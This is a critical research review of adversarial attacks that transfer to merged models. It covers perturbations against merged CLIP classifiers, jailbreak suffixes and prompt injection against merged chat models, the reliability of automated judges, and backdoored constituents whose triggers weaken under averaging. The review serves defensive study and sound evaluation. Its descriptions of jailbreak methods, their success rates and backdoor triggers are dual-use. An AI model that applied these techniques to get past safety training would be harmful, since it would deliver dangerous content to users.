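The fine-tuned ResNet-50 has the highest relative rate of any surrogate in the table, but it ranks third by the share of answers changed, far behind the constituent. Its relative rate is high because NI-FGSM did badly on ResNet-50 itself, changing only 35% of the fine-tuned version's answers on Cars. Gangwal and Sharma conclude from such figures that an attack from a different architecture can be more effective than a white-box attack. But the white-box attack in that comparison is on the ResNet-50 surrogate, not the merged model.

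The low relative rates are also misleading. The 56% rate from the base on MNIST suggests that merging gave some protection, but the same calculation for the fine-tuned model gives 23%.

Measured by the number of changed answers, the merged models' own base was a much better surrogate than the ResNet-50 without fine-tuning. The advantage was greatest against the averaged model, at 32 percentage points, and was 18 points against task arithmetic. An attacker who could fine-tune a ResNet-50 for the task would do nearly as well as one with the right base, but fine-tuning requires labelled training images, which Gangwal and Sharma assume the attacker doesn't have.

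Switching from CLIP's ViT-B/32 to its ResNet-50 changes both the architecture and the pretrained weights, so the comparison can't show which of them the attacker needs. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, varied architecture and pretraining separately. They trained 60 detectors of faked faces from six architectures, each with two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. The largest gain in success rate was 22 percentage points for one attack, from sharing the target's architecture, and 21 points for another, from sharing its kind of pretraining. None of the detectors was a merged model, but an attacker who holds a merged model's base has the same architecture and pretraining as the target.

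### Which merging methods are most exposed

Gangwal and Sharma conclude that stronger merging methods, by which they mean more accurate ones, increase the risk of transfer attacks. They also conclude that weight averaging, the least accurate method, is the most vulnerable. These conclusions seem to contradict each other, and the researchers treat weight averaging as an outlier.

Much of the tension disappears when attacks from the base are considered separately from attacks from a constituent, but the researchers pooled them. For each pair of merging methods, they took the difference in success for every combination of surrogate, task and attack. They used a t-test if the differences followed a bell curve and otherwise a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which relies on the ranks of the differences, and they corrected for the number of tests.

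In the pooled data, AdaMerging was much more vulnerable than task arithmetic and slightly more vulnerable than TIES. The difference from TIES was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but when the researchers tested each attack separately, AdaMerging and TIES didn't differ significantly for any of the five.

With a constituent model as the surrogate, AdaMerging was more vulnerable than TIES on average for all five attacks. With the base as the surrogate, the two were within half a percentage point of each other for three attacks, and AdaMerging was three to four points less vulnerable to PGD and NI-FGSM. The claim that stronger merging methods are more vulnerable therefore fits an attacker who holds a constituent better than one who holds only the base. For the base-only attacker, there is no simple trend between a method's accuracy and its vulnerability to NI-FGSM. From least to most accurate,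 the methods are weight averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and AdaMerging. From most to least vulnerable, they are weight averaging, TIES, AdaMerging and task arithmetic.

Weight averaging shows the opposite pattern. It was the most vulnerable of the four methods in all 35 combinations of task and attack when the attacks were built on the base model, but it was more vulnerable than AdaMerging in only 10 of 35 when they were built on a constituent model. The researchers' finding that weight averaging is the most exposed method therefore applies specifically to attackers who have the base. They acknowledge that they formed this hypothesis after seeing the pattern in their results, which makes the p-values less persuasive than usual, but 35 out of 35 is unlikely to be due to chance.

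This also makes their averaged-gradients explanation less convincing. A gradient near the centre of the constituents' gradients should help an attacker who holds a constituent at least as much as one who holds the base. But the advantage appears mainly for attackers with the base, as one would expect if weight averaging leaves the merged model too close to the base.

### Representation surgery

Representation surgery makes a merged model's features more like those of a constituent model, so Gangwal and Sharma predicted that it would make attacks built on the base model less successful and attacks built on the constituent more successful. The NI-FGSM averages over the seven tasks match this prediction.

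| Merging method | From the base, without and with surgery | From the constituent, without and with surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 76.3 → 71.9 | 93.6 → 95.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 63.9 → 58.5 | 93.5 → 94.9 |
| TIES | 68.7 → 64.9 | 94.2 → 96.1 |
| AdaMerging | 64.7 → 63.1 | 94.9 → 96.0 |

For attacks built on the base, the reduction in success was statistically significant with all five methods, and sometimes much larger than with NI-FGSM. On EuroSAT, for example, surgery cut the success of TI-FGSM against the averaged model from 38% to 17%. For attacks built on the constituent, the increase in success was significant with I-FGSM, PGD and NI-FGSM, but not with TI-FGSM. With FGSM, surgery reduced success instead. After seeing this result, the researchers suggested that FGSM is a weak attack that surgery can stop.

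Surgery also raised the averaged model's accuracy from 66% to 82%, so an owner facing a base-only attacker doesn't have to choose between accuracy and security. Gangwal and Sharma suspect that merging may fundamentally conflict with resisting transfer attacks, because a good merge has to resemble its constituents. That would mainly be a problem when the constituents are public. If only the base is public, making the merge more like its constituents should help it resist attacks built on the base.

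Even with surgery, the averaged model changed its answer on 72% of pictures attacked using the base model, compared with 50% for the fine-tuned models.

### Targeted attacks

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give one particular wrong label. Someone trying to get a photograph of a gun past a filter might want the model to label it a camera. Gangwal and Sharma chose target labels at random and used NI-FGSM. Attacks built on the base produced the chosen label on 75% to almost 100% of pictures, depending on the task, when tested on the base itself, but almost never did on the merged models. The relative rate was therefore 0.14% for attacks built on the base, compared with 80.55% for those built on the constituent.

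Targeted attacks built on the base model succeeded on 0.02% to 0.11% of pictures against the unmerged fine-tuned models, a lower rate than against most of the merged models. The researchers conclude that merging successfully defends against these attacks, but their results suggest that any protection came from fine-tuning.

Even without merging, targeted attacks often transfer poorly between models. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) describes them as far less successful than untargeted attacks and notes that many transfer studies leave them out for this reason. Many directions can easily take an image out of the region for "gun", but only a few lead to "camera", and those few may differ between models.

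The reported rates are also lower than chance alone might produce. Before any attack, the averaged model mislabelled 27.5% of the EuroSAT pictures. EuroSAT has ten categories, so if the target is a wrong label chosen at random for each picture, the model should already give that label to about 3% of the pictures. The published rate is 0.11%. The researchers may have excluded such pictures, but they don't explain how they counted a targeted success.

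An owner shouldn't assume that the base is useless for targeted attacks. NI-FGSM isn't designed specifically for them, and other methods have done much better with CLIP as the surrogate. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacked seven classifiers of small everyday pictures from CIFAR-100 and got them to answer "bicycle" on 85% to 97% of the attacked pictures. For the label "road", success ranged from 15% to 93%. The paper didn't test merged models, and its classifiers weren't fine-tuned from CLIP, so the method might do better or worse against a merge of models that were.

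### Could lost accuracy explain the difference?

Weight averaging gave only 66% accuracy, compared with 93% for the fine-tuned models. Because any changed answer counts as a successful attack, some of the apparent harm from merging could come from pictures that the merged model misclassified before the attack.

Other researchers avoid this problem by leaving those images out. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) used only images that every model in the comparison classified correctly. Mamede and colleagues counted only the fakes that each target had recognised as fakes before the attack, so that a detector's existing mistakes wouldn't count as successful attacks.

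Gangwal and Sharma don't give a success rate for correctly labelled pictures, but their figures are enough to put limits on it. Let $a$ be a model's accuracy and $s$ its overall attack success rate. In the case most favourable to the model, the attack changes the answer on every picture that was already wrong, and only what is left over counts against it. In the least favourable case, every changed answer was a correct one. The success rate on correctly labelled pictures, $s_c$, must lie between the two:

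$$\frac{s-(1-a)}{a} \;\le\; s_c \;\le\; \frac{s}{a}.$$

On GTSRB, the averaged model classified 53.0% of the images correctly, and the NI-FGSM attack built on the base model changed 74.8% of its answers. Even if those changes included all of the 47.0% that were already wrong, the attack changed correct answers on at least 27.8% of all images, which is 52% of those the model had classified correctly. For the fine-tuned model, which was almost always right, that share is at most 31%.

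The next table consistently favours merging, using the highest possible rate for the fine-tuned model and the lowest possible rate for the averaged one. The calculation assumes that accuracy on the attacked half of the test set was about the same as the published accuracy.

| Task | Fine-tuned, at most | Weight averaging, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 100% | 88% |
| MNIST | 21% | 68% |
| EuroSAT | 69% | 72% |
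| GTSRB | 31% | 52% |
| SVHN | 21% | 46% |
| RESISC45 | 73% | 71% |
| DTD | 68% | 44% |

On MNIST, GTSRB and SVHN, the averaged model was clearly easier to attack even on images it classified correctly, and so were all the other merged models, with or without surgery. On EuroSAT, the difference is too small to rely on. On Cars, RESISC45 and DTD, the limits overlap, so lost accuracy could explain the whole difference.

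This accounts for images the merged model already misclassified, but not for images it classified correctly by a thin margin. The best check within the published data is to look at merges nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned model.

On MNIST, AdaMerging was 99.4% accurate and the fine-tuned model 99.7%, but NI-FGSM attacks built on the base model changed 36.5% of AdaMerging's answers and 21.4% of the fine-tuned model's. PGD attacks changed 18.3% and 1.5%, respectively. Weight averaging with surgery was 97.8% accurate, but NI-FGSM changed 70.2% of its answers, which a two-point loss in accuracy can't explain on its own.

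The results on EuroSAT are less clear. With surgery, all four merges were about 96% accurate, compared with 99.9% for the fine-tuned model. NI-FGSM attacks built on the base model succeeded less often on three of these merges than on the fine-tuned model, and about as often on the fourth. But the other four attacks succeeded more often on the merges in 15 of 16 comparisons. I-FGSM, for example, changed 31% of the fine-tuned model's answers and between 43% and 65% of the answers from each merge.

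If merged models were simply fragile, they should also be easier to attack without a surrogate. The Square attack, which doesn't use one, changed an average of 82% of the fine-tuned models' answers and 85% of the merged models'. That difference is small, but both figures are so high that a real difference would be hard to see. The researchers may also have used very few pictures, since their results for merged models are all multiples of 1/9 on DTD (such as 55.56% and 66.67%) and of 1/31 on RESISC45.

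There is some evidence that ordinary image corruption doesn't lower the accuracy of merged classifiers very much. *BD-Merging* (2026) tested similar merges of CLIP models on corrupted images, and the milder of two corruption levels reduced a TIES merge's average accuracy from 72.9% to 68.1%. These corruptions aren't the same size as an attacker's changes, so the comparison is loose. A better control would change every pixel at random by as much as the attacker is allowed to, and count how often each model's answer changes. Subtracting that rate from the attack's success rate would show how much of the success came from the attacker's knowledge of the base.

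Merging still has a real effect after these checks on at least the digit and traffic-sign tasks. The size of the effect on the other tasks is not yet known, but Gangwal and Sharma could probably calculate it from their existing data by counting only the pictures that both models had labelled correctly.

### Replications and newer merges

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments on merged classifiers. Zhe and colleagues tested only language models. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) examines whether attacks transfer between the original CLIP and models adapted from it for particular tasks, but it does not cover merges of those models.

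A replication should vary the constituent models, because Gangwal and Sharma merged the same seven every time, and results from one set may not apply to another. The choice of constituents made a large difference in *Mixup Model Merge* (2025), which tested merged language models on judging whether a film review was positive. When the researchers altered the spelling of the prompts, a merge of a general instruction-following model and a mathematics model lost 2.6% of its accuracy, while a merge of the mathematics model and a coding model lost 11.7%. These were task-arithmetic merges attacked directly, so the results don't measure transfer from a base model.

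Merging methods have also improved. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 86.8% on eight image tasks when AdaMerging is used to merge ViT-B/32 models first adapted for merging. Ordinary AdaMerging reached 81.1%. With ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP, merging the adapted models gave 93.9% accuracy. If attacks were tested on merges this accurate and on the fine-tuned models that went into them, lost accuracy could explain much less of the result.

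## Language models: jailbreaks that work across merged models

Only Zhe and colleagues appear to have tested whether jailbreaks transfer to merged language models the attacker hasn't seen. Their attack, Basin-Aware Jailbreak, looks for a suffix that works even on the most resistant member of a merged family. It drew harmful answers to 73% of requests on average, compared with 46% for the best attacks built on the base alone. The researchers conclude that merging exposes weaknesses in the shared base. But they built their attack on merged models, so its success doesn't show what an attacker with only the base can do. Attacks built on the base alone did about as well on fine-tuned chat models as on merged ones.

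### Success rates on six merged families

Each base model had five fine-tuned versions. Each target was a merge of two of them, and the surrogate was a merge of the other three. The harmful requests came from AdvBench. The table gives transfer success rates as percentages, averaged over all ten target pairs.

| Base of the merged family | Best attack that needs no surrogate | Best attack built on the base alone | New attack, built on other merges |
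|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 17.8 | 31.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 26.6 | 28.6 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.7 | 39.8 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B-chat | 14.7 | 77.2 | 89.1 |
| Qwen-7B-chat | 22.7 | 55.4 | 77.6 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 15.5 | 44.7 | 74.8 |
| Average | 20.0 | 46.2 | 72.8 |

The table leaves out one earlier attack, the ensemble built on Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna. It was the best earlier attack on Llama-2-7B merges, succeeding on 43.6% of requests, but it used a second surrogate as well as the base. With the ensemble included, the best earlier attack succeeded on 28.6% to 77.2% of requests, depending on the base.

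An attacker who holds only the base model can therefore jailbreak some families of merged models often and others much less often. AutoDAN, using only the base model, succeeded on over three-quarters of requests against merges of DeepSeek. Having the base model gave almost no advantage against merges of Llama-2-13B. Translating the request into another language, which doesn't require the base model, worked 26.6% of the time against those merges. This beat five of the six attacks built on the base model and came within two percentage points of the best one, SCAV.

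SCAV was the best base-only attack on five of the six families, and on DeepSeek it trailed AutoDAN by only 0.4 points. An attacker who always used SCAV would therefore have done almost as well as one who knew the best method for each family.

### How much the surrogates contributed

The new attack beat every earlier attack on every family, but it used merged surrogates and most earlier attacks didn't. So Zhe and colleagues reran three earlier attacks with surrogates from the same merged family and a similar amount of computation. The arrows in the table show how each attack's success changed.

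| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.7 → 34.0 | 17.4 → 22.0 | 19.8 → 48.4 |
| AutoDAN | 10.4 → 12.0 | 19.2 → 21.0 | 55.0 → 61.7 |
| GCG ensemble | 43.6 → 41.6 | 1.2 → 29.8 | 7.6 → 53.1 |
| New attack | 65.8 | 68.2 | 77.6 |

The researchers' figures show their attack beating the best rival by 24.2 points on Llama-2-7B, 38.4 on Llama-3-8B and 15.9 on Qwen-7B, where AutoDAN did well. They write that the lead was 24 to 48 points on all three bases, but the Qwen-7B figure is below that range.

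The comparison also leaves out SCAV, the strongest of the earlier attacks. SCAV built on the base model alone had a 39.8% success rate on merges of Llama-3-8B, about ten points higher than any of the three rival attacks reached with merged surrogates. If merged surrogates had helped SCAV as much as they helped GCG on Qwen, SCAV would have matched the new attack on the Llama merges.

The description of the ensemble also seems wrong. The researchers say they built it from three merges that shared no constituents, each made from three fine-tuned models. That would take nine fine-tuned models, but each base had only five, two of which were already in the target. Either the surrogates shared constituents or some of them contained the target's own constituents, which would have given the ensemble an unfair advantage.

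Another experiment tested the attack's main idea, which is to concentrate on resistant members of the family. When the researchers instead used surrogates with random merging coefficients, average success fell from 72.8% to 51.0%.

| Base | Resistant merges | Random merges | SCAV, built on the base alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 65.8 | 32.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 61.3 | 35.7 | 28.6 |
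| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.2 | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B-chat | 89.1 | 72.1 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-7B-chat | 77.6 | 68.8 | 55.4 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 74.8 | 57.2 | 44.7 |

With random merges, the attack did no better on Llama-3-8B than SCAV built from the base model. It did worse on DeepSeek and barely better on Llama-2-7B. At least for those three families, an attacker doesn't gain much just by having some merges to practise on, and the choice of merges matters more. The search procedure also matters. With a GCG-style search, the new attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B fell to 53.2%, still well above GCG's own 20.7%.

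None of these experiments ran the new attack with the base model as its only surrogate. Such a test would show how well the attack works for someone who has only the base model, and how much the merged surrogates add.

### Merging methods, number formats and constituents

Choosing a different merging method does little to stop this attack. Zhe and colleagues tested six methods on Llama-2-7B. The attack's success rate was 67.5% with DELLA, 67.4% with plain averaging, 65.8% with task arithmetic, 65.4% with TIES, 60.6% with a combination of DARE and TIES, and 58.2% with Model Stock. Storing the weights in 8-bit or 4-bit form to save memory changed these rates by at most 2.5 points, and watermarking the output changed them by at most 3.2 points.

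Model Stock was the least exposed method, even though it moves the plain average towards the base. If being closer to the base made merged chat models easier to attack, Model Stock should have been among the most exposed methods, as weight averaging was for the image classifiers. However, the attacker in this test practised on task-arithmetic merges, so Model Stock may have been less exposed only because its merges resemble those less.

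The choice of constituents affected jailbreak success more than the merging method did. Averaged over four methods, success ranged from 75.5% on merges of the Alpaca model (general instructions) and the mathematics model to 43.8% on merges of the mathematics model and CodeEvol, one of the two coding models. The researchers suggest, but don't test, that this last pair may lie in a different low-loss basin from the surrogates. Success was higher when either model was merged with others, averaging 64% to 76% on the mathematics model's other three merges and 68% to 73% on CodeEvol's.

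A simpler explanation, that the surrogate for this pair was unusually unlike the target, doesn't explain much. That surrogate combined the two general-instruction models and the other coding model. It did not include the mathematics model, but neither did the surrogates for the mathematics model's other merges.

The attack doesn't seem to require the surrogate to share tasks with the target. When the target combined a summarisation model and a dialogue model, success rates were 72%, 73% and 69% with surrogates made from two, three and four other models. The researchers also say that the attack works on merges of more than two models, but the experiment they refer to varies the number of models in the surrogate, and the target still combined only two. Gangwal and Sharma's merged classifiers combined seven.

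### Merged models and fine-tuned models

An experiment in the appendix provides the most direct evidence that merging makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Zhe and colleagues ran their attack on the individual fine-tuned models, using surrogates that didn't contain the target. It succeeded on 27% to 51% of requests and averaged 38.1%, about half its average on merged models.

The same pattern appears among individual Llama-2-7B models. The attack succeeded on 32% of requests against the Alpaca model and 34% against the mathematics model, but on 75% against their task-arithmetic merge. Across the ten pairs and four merging methods, 39 of the 40 merges were easier to attack than either of the models they combined. The exception was the TIES merge of the weak pair, where the attack succeeded on 31% of requests.

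These differences are too large to be due to chance. The researchers take them to mean that merged models are less secure, but don't discuss whether the suffixes may just work better on the kind of model they were adjusted on.

Results from Tan and colleagues support that possibility. They fine-tuned the same six base models on the same five datasets and tested some of the same attacks on the fine-tuned models without merging them. The table combines the two papers' averages.

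| Attack | On fine-tuned models | On merged models |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack built on the base alone | 44.5 | 46.2 |
| New attack, built on merges | 38.1 | 72.8 |
| Tan and colleagues' attack, using the base and fine-tuned relatives | 72.5 | Not tested |

Each attack seems to work best on the kind of model it was built on, so fine-tuned models are probably not much more secure than merged ones. The new attack did worse on fine-tuned models than older attacks that used only the base. The difference was clearest on the fine-tuned DeepSeek models, where the new attack averaged 48.8% and AutoDAN, built on the base, reached 78.6%. The attack that used fine-tuned relatives did as well on fine-tuned models as the attack that used merges did on merges.

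The geometry also suggests this. Suppose all five fine-tuned models are at distance $r$ from the base, with task vectors at right angles. The average of three of them is then $0.91r$ from the average of the other two, but $1.15r$ from either of those two alone, so a merged target is closer to a merged surrogate than a fine-tuned target is. Distance is only a rough guide, as the classifier results showed, and the surrogates weren't plain averages. But the comparison would have favoured merged targets even if merging had no effect on security.

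### Six attacks built on the base

A fairer comparison uses attacks built on the base alone, since these favour neither kind of target. Six such attacks appear in both papers: GCG, AutoDAN, SCAV and three later refinements of GCG (TUJA, LSGM-LILA and Guiding-GCG). The averages below cover the six bases that the papers share.

| Attack built on the base | On fine-tuned models | On merged models | Difference |
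|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 17.6 | 18.1 | 0.5 |
| AutoDAN | 31.3 | 31.9 | 0.7 |
| TUJA | 26.0 | 27.7 | 1.7 |
| SCAV | 44.0 | 46.1 | 2.1 |
| LSGM-LILA | 15.1 | 15.4 | 0.3 |
| Guiding-GCG | 27.4 | 29.4 | 2.0 |

The merged models were slightly easier to attack with all six, by an average of 1.2 points. In the 36 separate comparisons, the two rates never differed by more than 5.6 points, and the merged models had the lower rate in 10.

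This small difference may not be real. Tan and colleagues exclude prompts that don't also defeat the base, which can only lower the rates for fine-tuned models. Counting both the same way would shrink the difference or reverse it. The two papers may also have used different training runs. The figures therefore don't show that merging makes a chat model any easier to attack from its base, though a difference of a few points in either direction is possible.

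They do seem to rule out an increase as large as the one in Gangwal and Sharma's classifiers. In some of those, merging undid protection that fine-tuning had added. Fine-tuning a chat model on mathematics or coding isn't meant to change its refusals, so merging has much less to undo.

### The missing control

Nobody has yet published the experiment that would settle whether jailbreaks built on a public base model also work on merged language models. Researchers would build one attack on the base model, then try the same prompts on the base model, each constituent model and the merged model, using the same judge and the same definition of success.

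If the merged model failed more often than its constituents, merging would have made it easier to attack. If it still failed less often than the base, merging would probably have undone some protection that fine-tuning had added. If it failed more often than even the base, merging would have created or exposed a weakness that the base didn't show. As with fine-tuned models, the experimenter would also need to repeat the test from an unrelated base.

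Zhe and colleagues had already built six attacks on each base and trained all the constituents, so they would only have had to send the existing prompts to a few more models. They could also have tried their own suffixes on the bases.

Such an experiment would need more requests than either paper seems to have used. With success rates near 28%, an experimenter would need around 1,300 independent attempts on each kind of model to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. Sending the same prompts to every model would reduce that number, because the experimenter could compare results prompt by prompt.

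### Does merging disturb safety training?

According to the researchers, safety training only suppresses the base model's harmful capabilities, and merging changes the weights enough to disturb this suppression. A weakness of the base model can then reappear in the merged model even when every model that went into it is safe.

Merged models' responses to plain harmful requests show little sign of such a disturbance. Zhe and colleagues report in their main results that merged models complied with 0.0% of these requests, though a more detailed table gives rates of up to 0.04, presumably a fraction, or 4%. The constituent and base models also refused nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that merging didn't significantly weaken the models' safety training.

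That makes their position hard to follow. In one part of the appendix, they attribute the attack's success to weaknesses inherited from the base model and say that merging did not damage safety. Shortly afterwards, they attribute the vulnerability mainly to merging, because the attack was less successful on fine-tuned models. If the weakness comes from the base model and merging does no damage, the fine-tuned models should have it too.

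The explanation could still be right, because a model can refuse plain requests and still be easy to jailbreak. Safety training may affect mainly the first few words of an answer, in which case a merge could keep the opening refusal but lose any protection in the rest of the answer. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) set out to test this on newer models. They added the task vector of a mathematics model, at various strengths, to bases such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

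The researchers found that plain requests were a poor guide to safety. Gemma-2-9B complied with only 2% of them, but with 64% when the researchers put the requests into standard jailbreak wordings and kept the most compliant answer to each. The base model already had this weakness, and the rate was similar, at 60%, after they added the mathematics vector.

They also ran GCG directly on each model, using 50 requests. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

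| Base | Base itself | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 48 | 38 | 28 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 50 | 58 | 54 | 56 |

Each of these merges has only one task vector, so by the task-arithmetic formula the model at λ = 1 is the fine-tuned mathematics model, and those at 0.2 and 0.6 lie on the line between it and the base. The table comes close to the missing comparison of base, constituent and merge, and it shows no consistent increase in vulnerability from merging. On Qwen and Llama, the merges were easier to defend than the base. Ma and colleagues warn against reading this as a real improvement, because much of the apparent gain on plain requests came from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text.

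The figures are imprecise because there were so few requests. The 95% interval around Qwen's 28%, for example, runs from 17% to 42%. The test also differs from the missing control in two ways. The researchers ran GCG on each target separately, so the results describe an attacker who has the merged model's weights. They also merged in only one skill, so the results don't show what happens when several task vectors interfere with one another.

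The standard wordings are closer to the missing control because every model received the same ones. For Qwen2.5-14B, they succeeded more often on the mathematics merge than on the base (70% against 54%), but the difference is eight requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. They did not succeed more often on the merge for Gemma-2-9B, for Phi-4-mini (a small Microsoft model), where the rate fell from 16% to 14%, or for Qwen2.5-7B, where the base's rate was already 76%.

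The Mistral results best support the idea that harmless changes to the weights can disturb safety training. On a larger set of 400 plain requests, the base model complied with 48%. The mathematics model and the mathematics merges at λ = 0.6 each complied with 65%, so the damage came from fine-tuning and carried over to the merges.

In another experiment, merging preserved resistance to jailbreaks better than the ability to classify harm. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, one fine-tuned to refuse jailbreaks and the other to classify how harmful a request is. With all four merging methods they tried, the merged models refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, while their accuracy at classifying harm fell to 12.9% or lower. The setup favoured refusal, because one of the two models was trained specifically to refuse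 and had the larger task vector. The result shows that merging doesn't always disturb refusals, but most merges in practice include no such model.

### Why the suffixes fail on other families

Zhe and colleagues found that their suffixes were much less successful on merges from other bases, and they take this as evidence that the suffixes exploit weaknesses associated with the base. The result is good evidence that the suffixes depend on the model family, but it is little evidence about merging, because suffixes built without any merging often behave the same way.

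*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG on newer models, using it for prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Suffixes built for single tasks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, and 1.9% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These tests covered only 20 pairs of tasks, chosen because the attack had worked on Qwen3-4B, and none of the models was a merge.

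Two bases usually differ in their pretraining data, architecture and safety training, any of which could stop a suffix from transferring. Transfer may fail even between more similar models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) studied small models, of up to a billion parameters, from separate pretraining runs on the same kind of data. A jailbreak that worked on a model from one run could fail on a model from another. Some weaknesses may therefore be specific to one pretraining run, and every model that descends from that run's weights could inherit them. This fits the claim that a merged family shares weaknesses through its base, but it applies equally to fine-tuned models from the same base.

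### How much the judge's mistakes matter

The success rates depend on an automated judge. Zhe and colleagues used the judging method from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful behaviour, and checked by hand 50 answers from Llama-2-7B merges that it had marked as harmful. Two people classified the answers, with a third resolving disagreements, and found specific, usable harmful content in 34. The other 16 went along with the request but were vague, incomplete or framed as role-play, and none was gibberish.

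This rules out the worst possibility, that the attack produced nonsense and the judge labeled it harmful. But the judge's instructions exclude vague answers, so the judge arguably should have rejected many of the 16. If only the 34 count, the success rate on Llama-2-7B falls from 65.8% to about 45%, give or take 9 points for the small sample. The check covers only one base model, and it includes no answers that the judge marked as safe, so it can't show how many harmful answers the judge missed.

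Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 human-labelled answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. General chat models prompted to act as judges in some cases flagged fewer harmless answers, but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones.

The difference matters here because Zhe and colleagues say they ran the judge on Llama-2-13B-chat, and HarmBench's own classifier is a version of that model fine-tuned for judging. If Zhe and colleagues used the fine-tuned version, their rates are probably somewhat too high. If they used the ordinary chat model, it is much harder to say how far off the rates are, or in which direction.

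Adding a second judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a panel of judges could agree almost unanimously about some kinds of request and still disagree with people. On a sample of 100 hand-labelled answers, Ma and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier matched the human labels better on its own than when a second judge also had to agree.

If the judge makes similar mistakes on every model, its errors affect comparisons less than the rates themselves. Such errors are unlikely to explain why the new attack did nearly twice as well on merges as on fine-tuned models, though they could easily explain a difference of one or two points.

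### Sample size and the age of the models

Zhe and colleagues seem to have used 100 requests. They give that number for their measurements of computing time, and the success rates for individual models are all whole percentages, as they would be with 100 requests. If so, a 66% success rate for one merged model has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

The average over ten merges is more precise, but how much more depends on whether success varies mainly with the request or with the model. If the ten sets of results were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points. They probably aren't, because the merges share constituents and the researchers presumably sent the same requests to all of them. If some requests are hard for every merge, adding merges helps less, and the margin stays closer to 9. In either case, the leads of 20 or 30 points in the main results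 are too large to be sampling error, but the differences between most of the merging methods could be.

All six bases came out between July 2023 and April 2024, and later models have had different safety training. Ma and colleagues tested newer bases but considered a different attacker, and nobody appears to have repeated the transfer test on those bases. The strength of the base's safeguards clearly matters. The standard jailbreak wordings succeeded on 66% to 76% of requests against the mathematics merges of Qwen2.5-7B, but on only 22% to 24% against those of Llama-3.1-8B.

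The fine-tuning was also light, with one pass over each dataset. This should keep the constituent models close to the base and to one another, which probably makes attacks transfer more easily to both the fine-tuned and merged models. Merges on Hugging Face often combine models that were trained for much longer, and sometimes these models have had further safety training or are themselves merges. A suffix that works on a family of lightly trained models may not work on merges like these.

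## When a constituent is itself harmful

Anyone who holds the public base model can also become a supplier, the fourth level of access, and train harmful behaviour into a constituent that an owner merges. This attack changes the merged model's weights, whereas a jailbreak or an altered photograph does not. The harmful constituent merges as easily as a harmless one because it comes from the same base as the owner's other constituents.

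A constituent's harmful behaviour comes from its supplier's training, not from the base model, so an owner can remove the behaviour by leaving that constituent out of the merge. This doesn't remove a weakness inherited from the base, because every other constituent has it too. Zhe and colleagues trained all their constituents themselves on ordinary public datasets, so a harmful constituent can't explain their jailbreak results.

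### How averaging weakens a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare word or a small pattern in a picture, and then gives an output the attacker chose. Merging can remove a backdoor. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) showed this with BERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

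They trained five backdoored models, each of which labelled a review as negative if it contained that model's trigger. They then averaged each with clean models that had learned the same task from other review datasets. The table gives the percentage of triggered reviews that the models labelled as negative. The ranges cover different choices of clean models.

| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | One clean model added | Two added | Three added | A clean model alone |
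|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 78.0–99.5 | 22.3–53.8 | 13.1 | 8.6 |
| An added sentence | 100.0 | 23.9–99.4 | 6.2–30.5 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| An unusual sentence structure | 95.7 | 55.6–83.9 | 35.6–46.0 | 30.1 | 16.8 |
| Swapped synonyms | 97.9 | 68.8–89.9 | 44.7–62.0 | 36.9 | 21.5 |
| Words linked to the label | 81.5 | 52.2–64.3 | 45.6–50.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 |

The last column is the baseline, because adding a trigger changes the text and can make even a clean model misclassify some positive reviews as negative. Relative to that baseline, three clean models nearly eliminated the backdoors in the first, second and last rows.

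The merging formula explains why. Split the backdoored constituent's task vector into $\tau_b$, which carries the useful skill, and $\beta$, which carries the backdoor. If the owner gives this constituent the coefficient $\lambda_b$, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda_b(\tau_b+\beta) + \sum_{i\neq b}\lambda_i\tau_i,$$

and it contains only $\lambda_b\beta$ of the backdoor. Under plain averaging, $\lambda_b$ is $1/T$, so each extra constituent shrinks it further.

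Suppose the trigger raises the score for "negative" by 10 points in the backdoored model, and "positive" is normally 4 points ahead. If the trigger's effect is proportional to the coefficient, an average of two models keeps 5 of the 10 points and the backdoor still works. An average of three keeps 3.3 and it fails. In general, a trigger that adds $b$ points overcomes a lead of $m$ points only if

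$$\lambda_b\,b > m.$$

Real reviews have different leads, so the success rate falls gradually as the coefficient shrinks.

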